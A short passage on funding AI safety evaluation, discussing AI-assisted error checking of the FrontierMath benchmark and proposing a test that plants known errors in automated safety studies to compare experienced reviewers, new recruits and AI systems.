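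AI may eventually help with the checking. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged faults that expert mathematicians had missed, and Epoch's staff checked and corrected the problems within about a month. Chen and colleagues suggest having AI turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. If this works, even tests will be cheaper to build later, and funders will have less reason to pay for them now.

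Before deciding how much to save for later, a funder could test how much human judgement is needed by planting known errors in automated safety studies and asking experienced reviewers, new recruits and AI systems to find them. If the experienced reviewers caught far more than the others, the funder would have good reason to start training reviewers early, since experience takes years to acquire. If the AI systems did as well as the experienced reviewers, saving would look much safer, though the test would only cover errors that people know how to plant.
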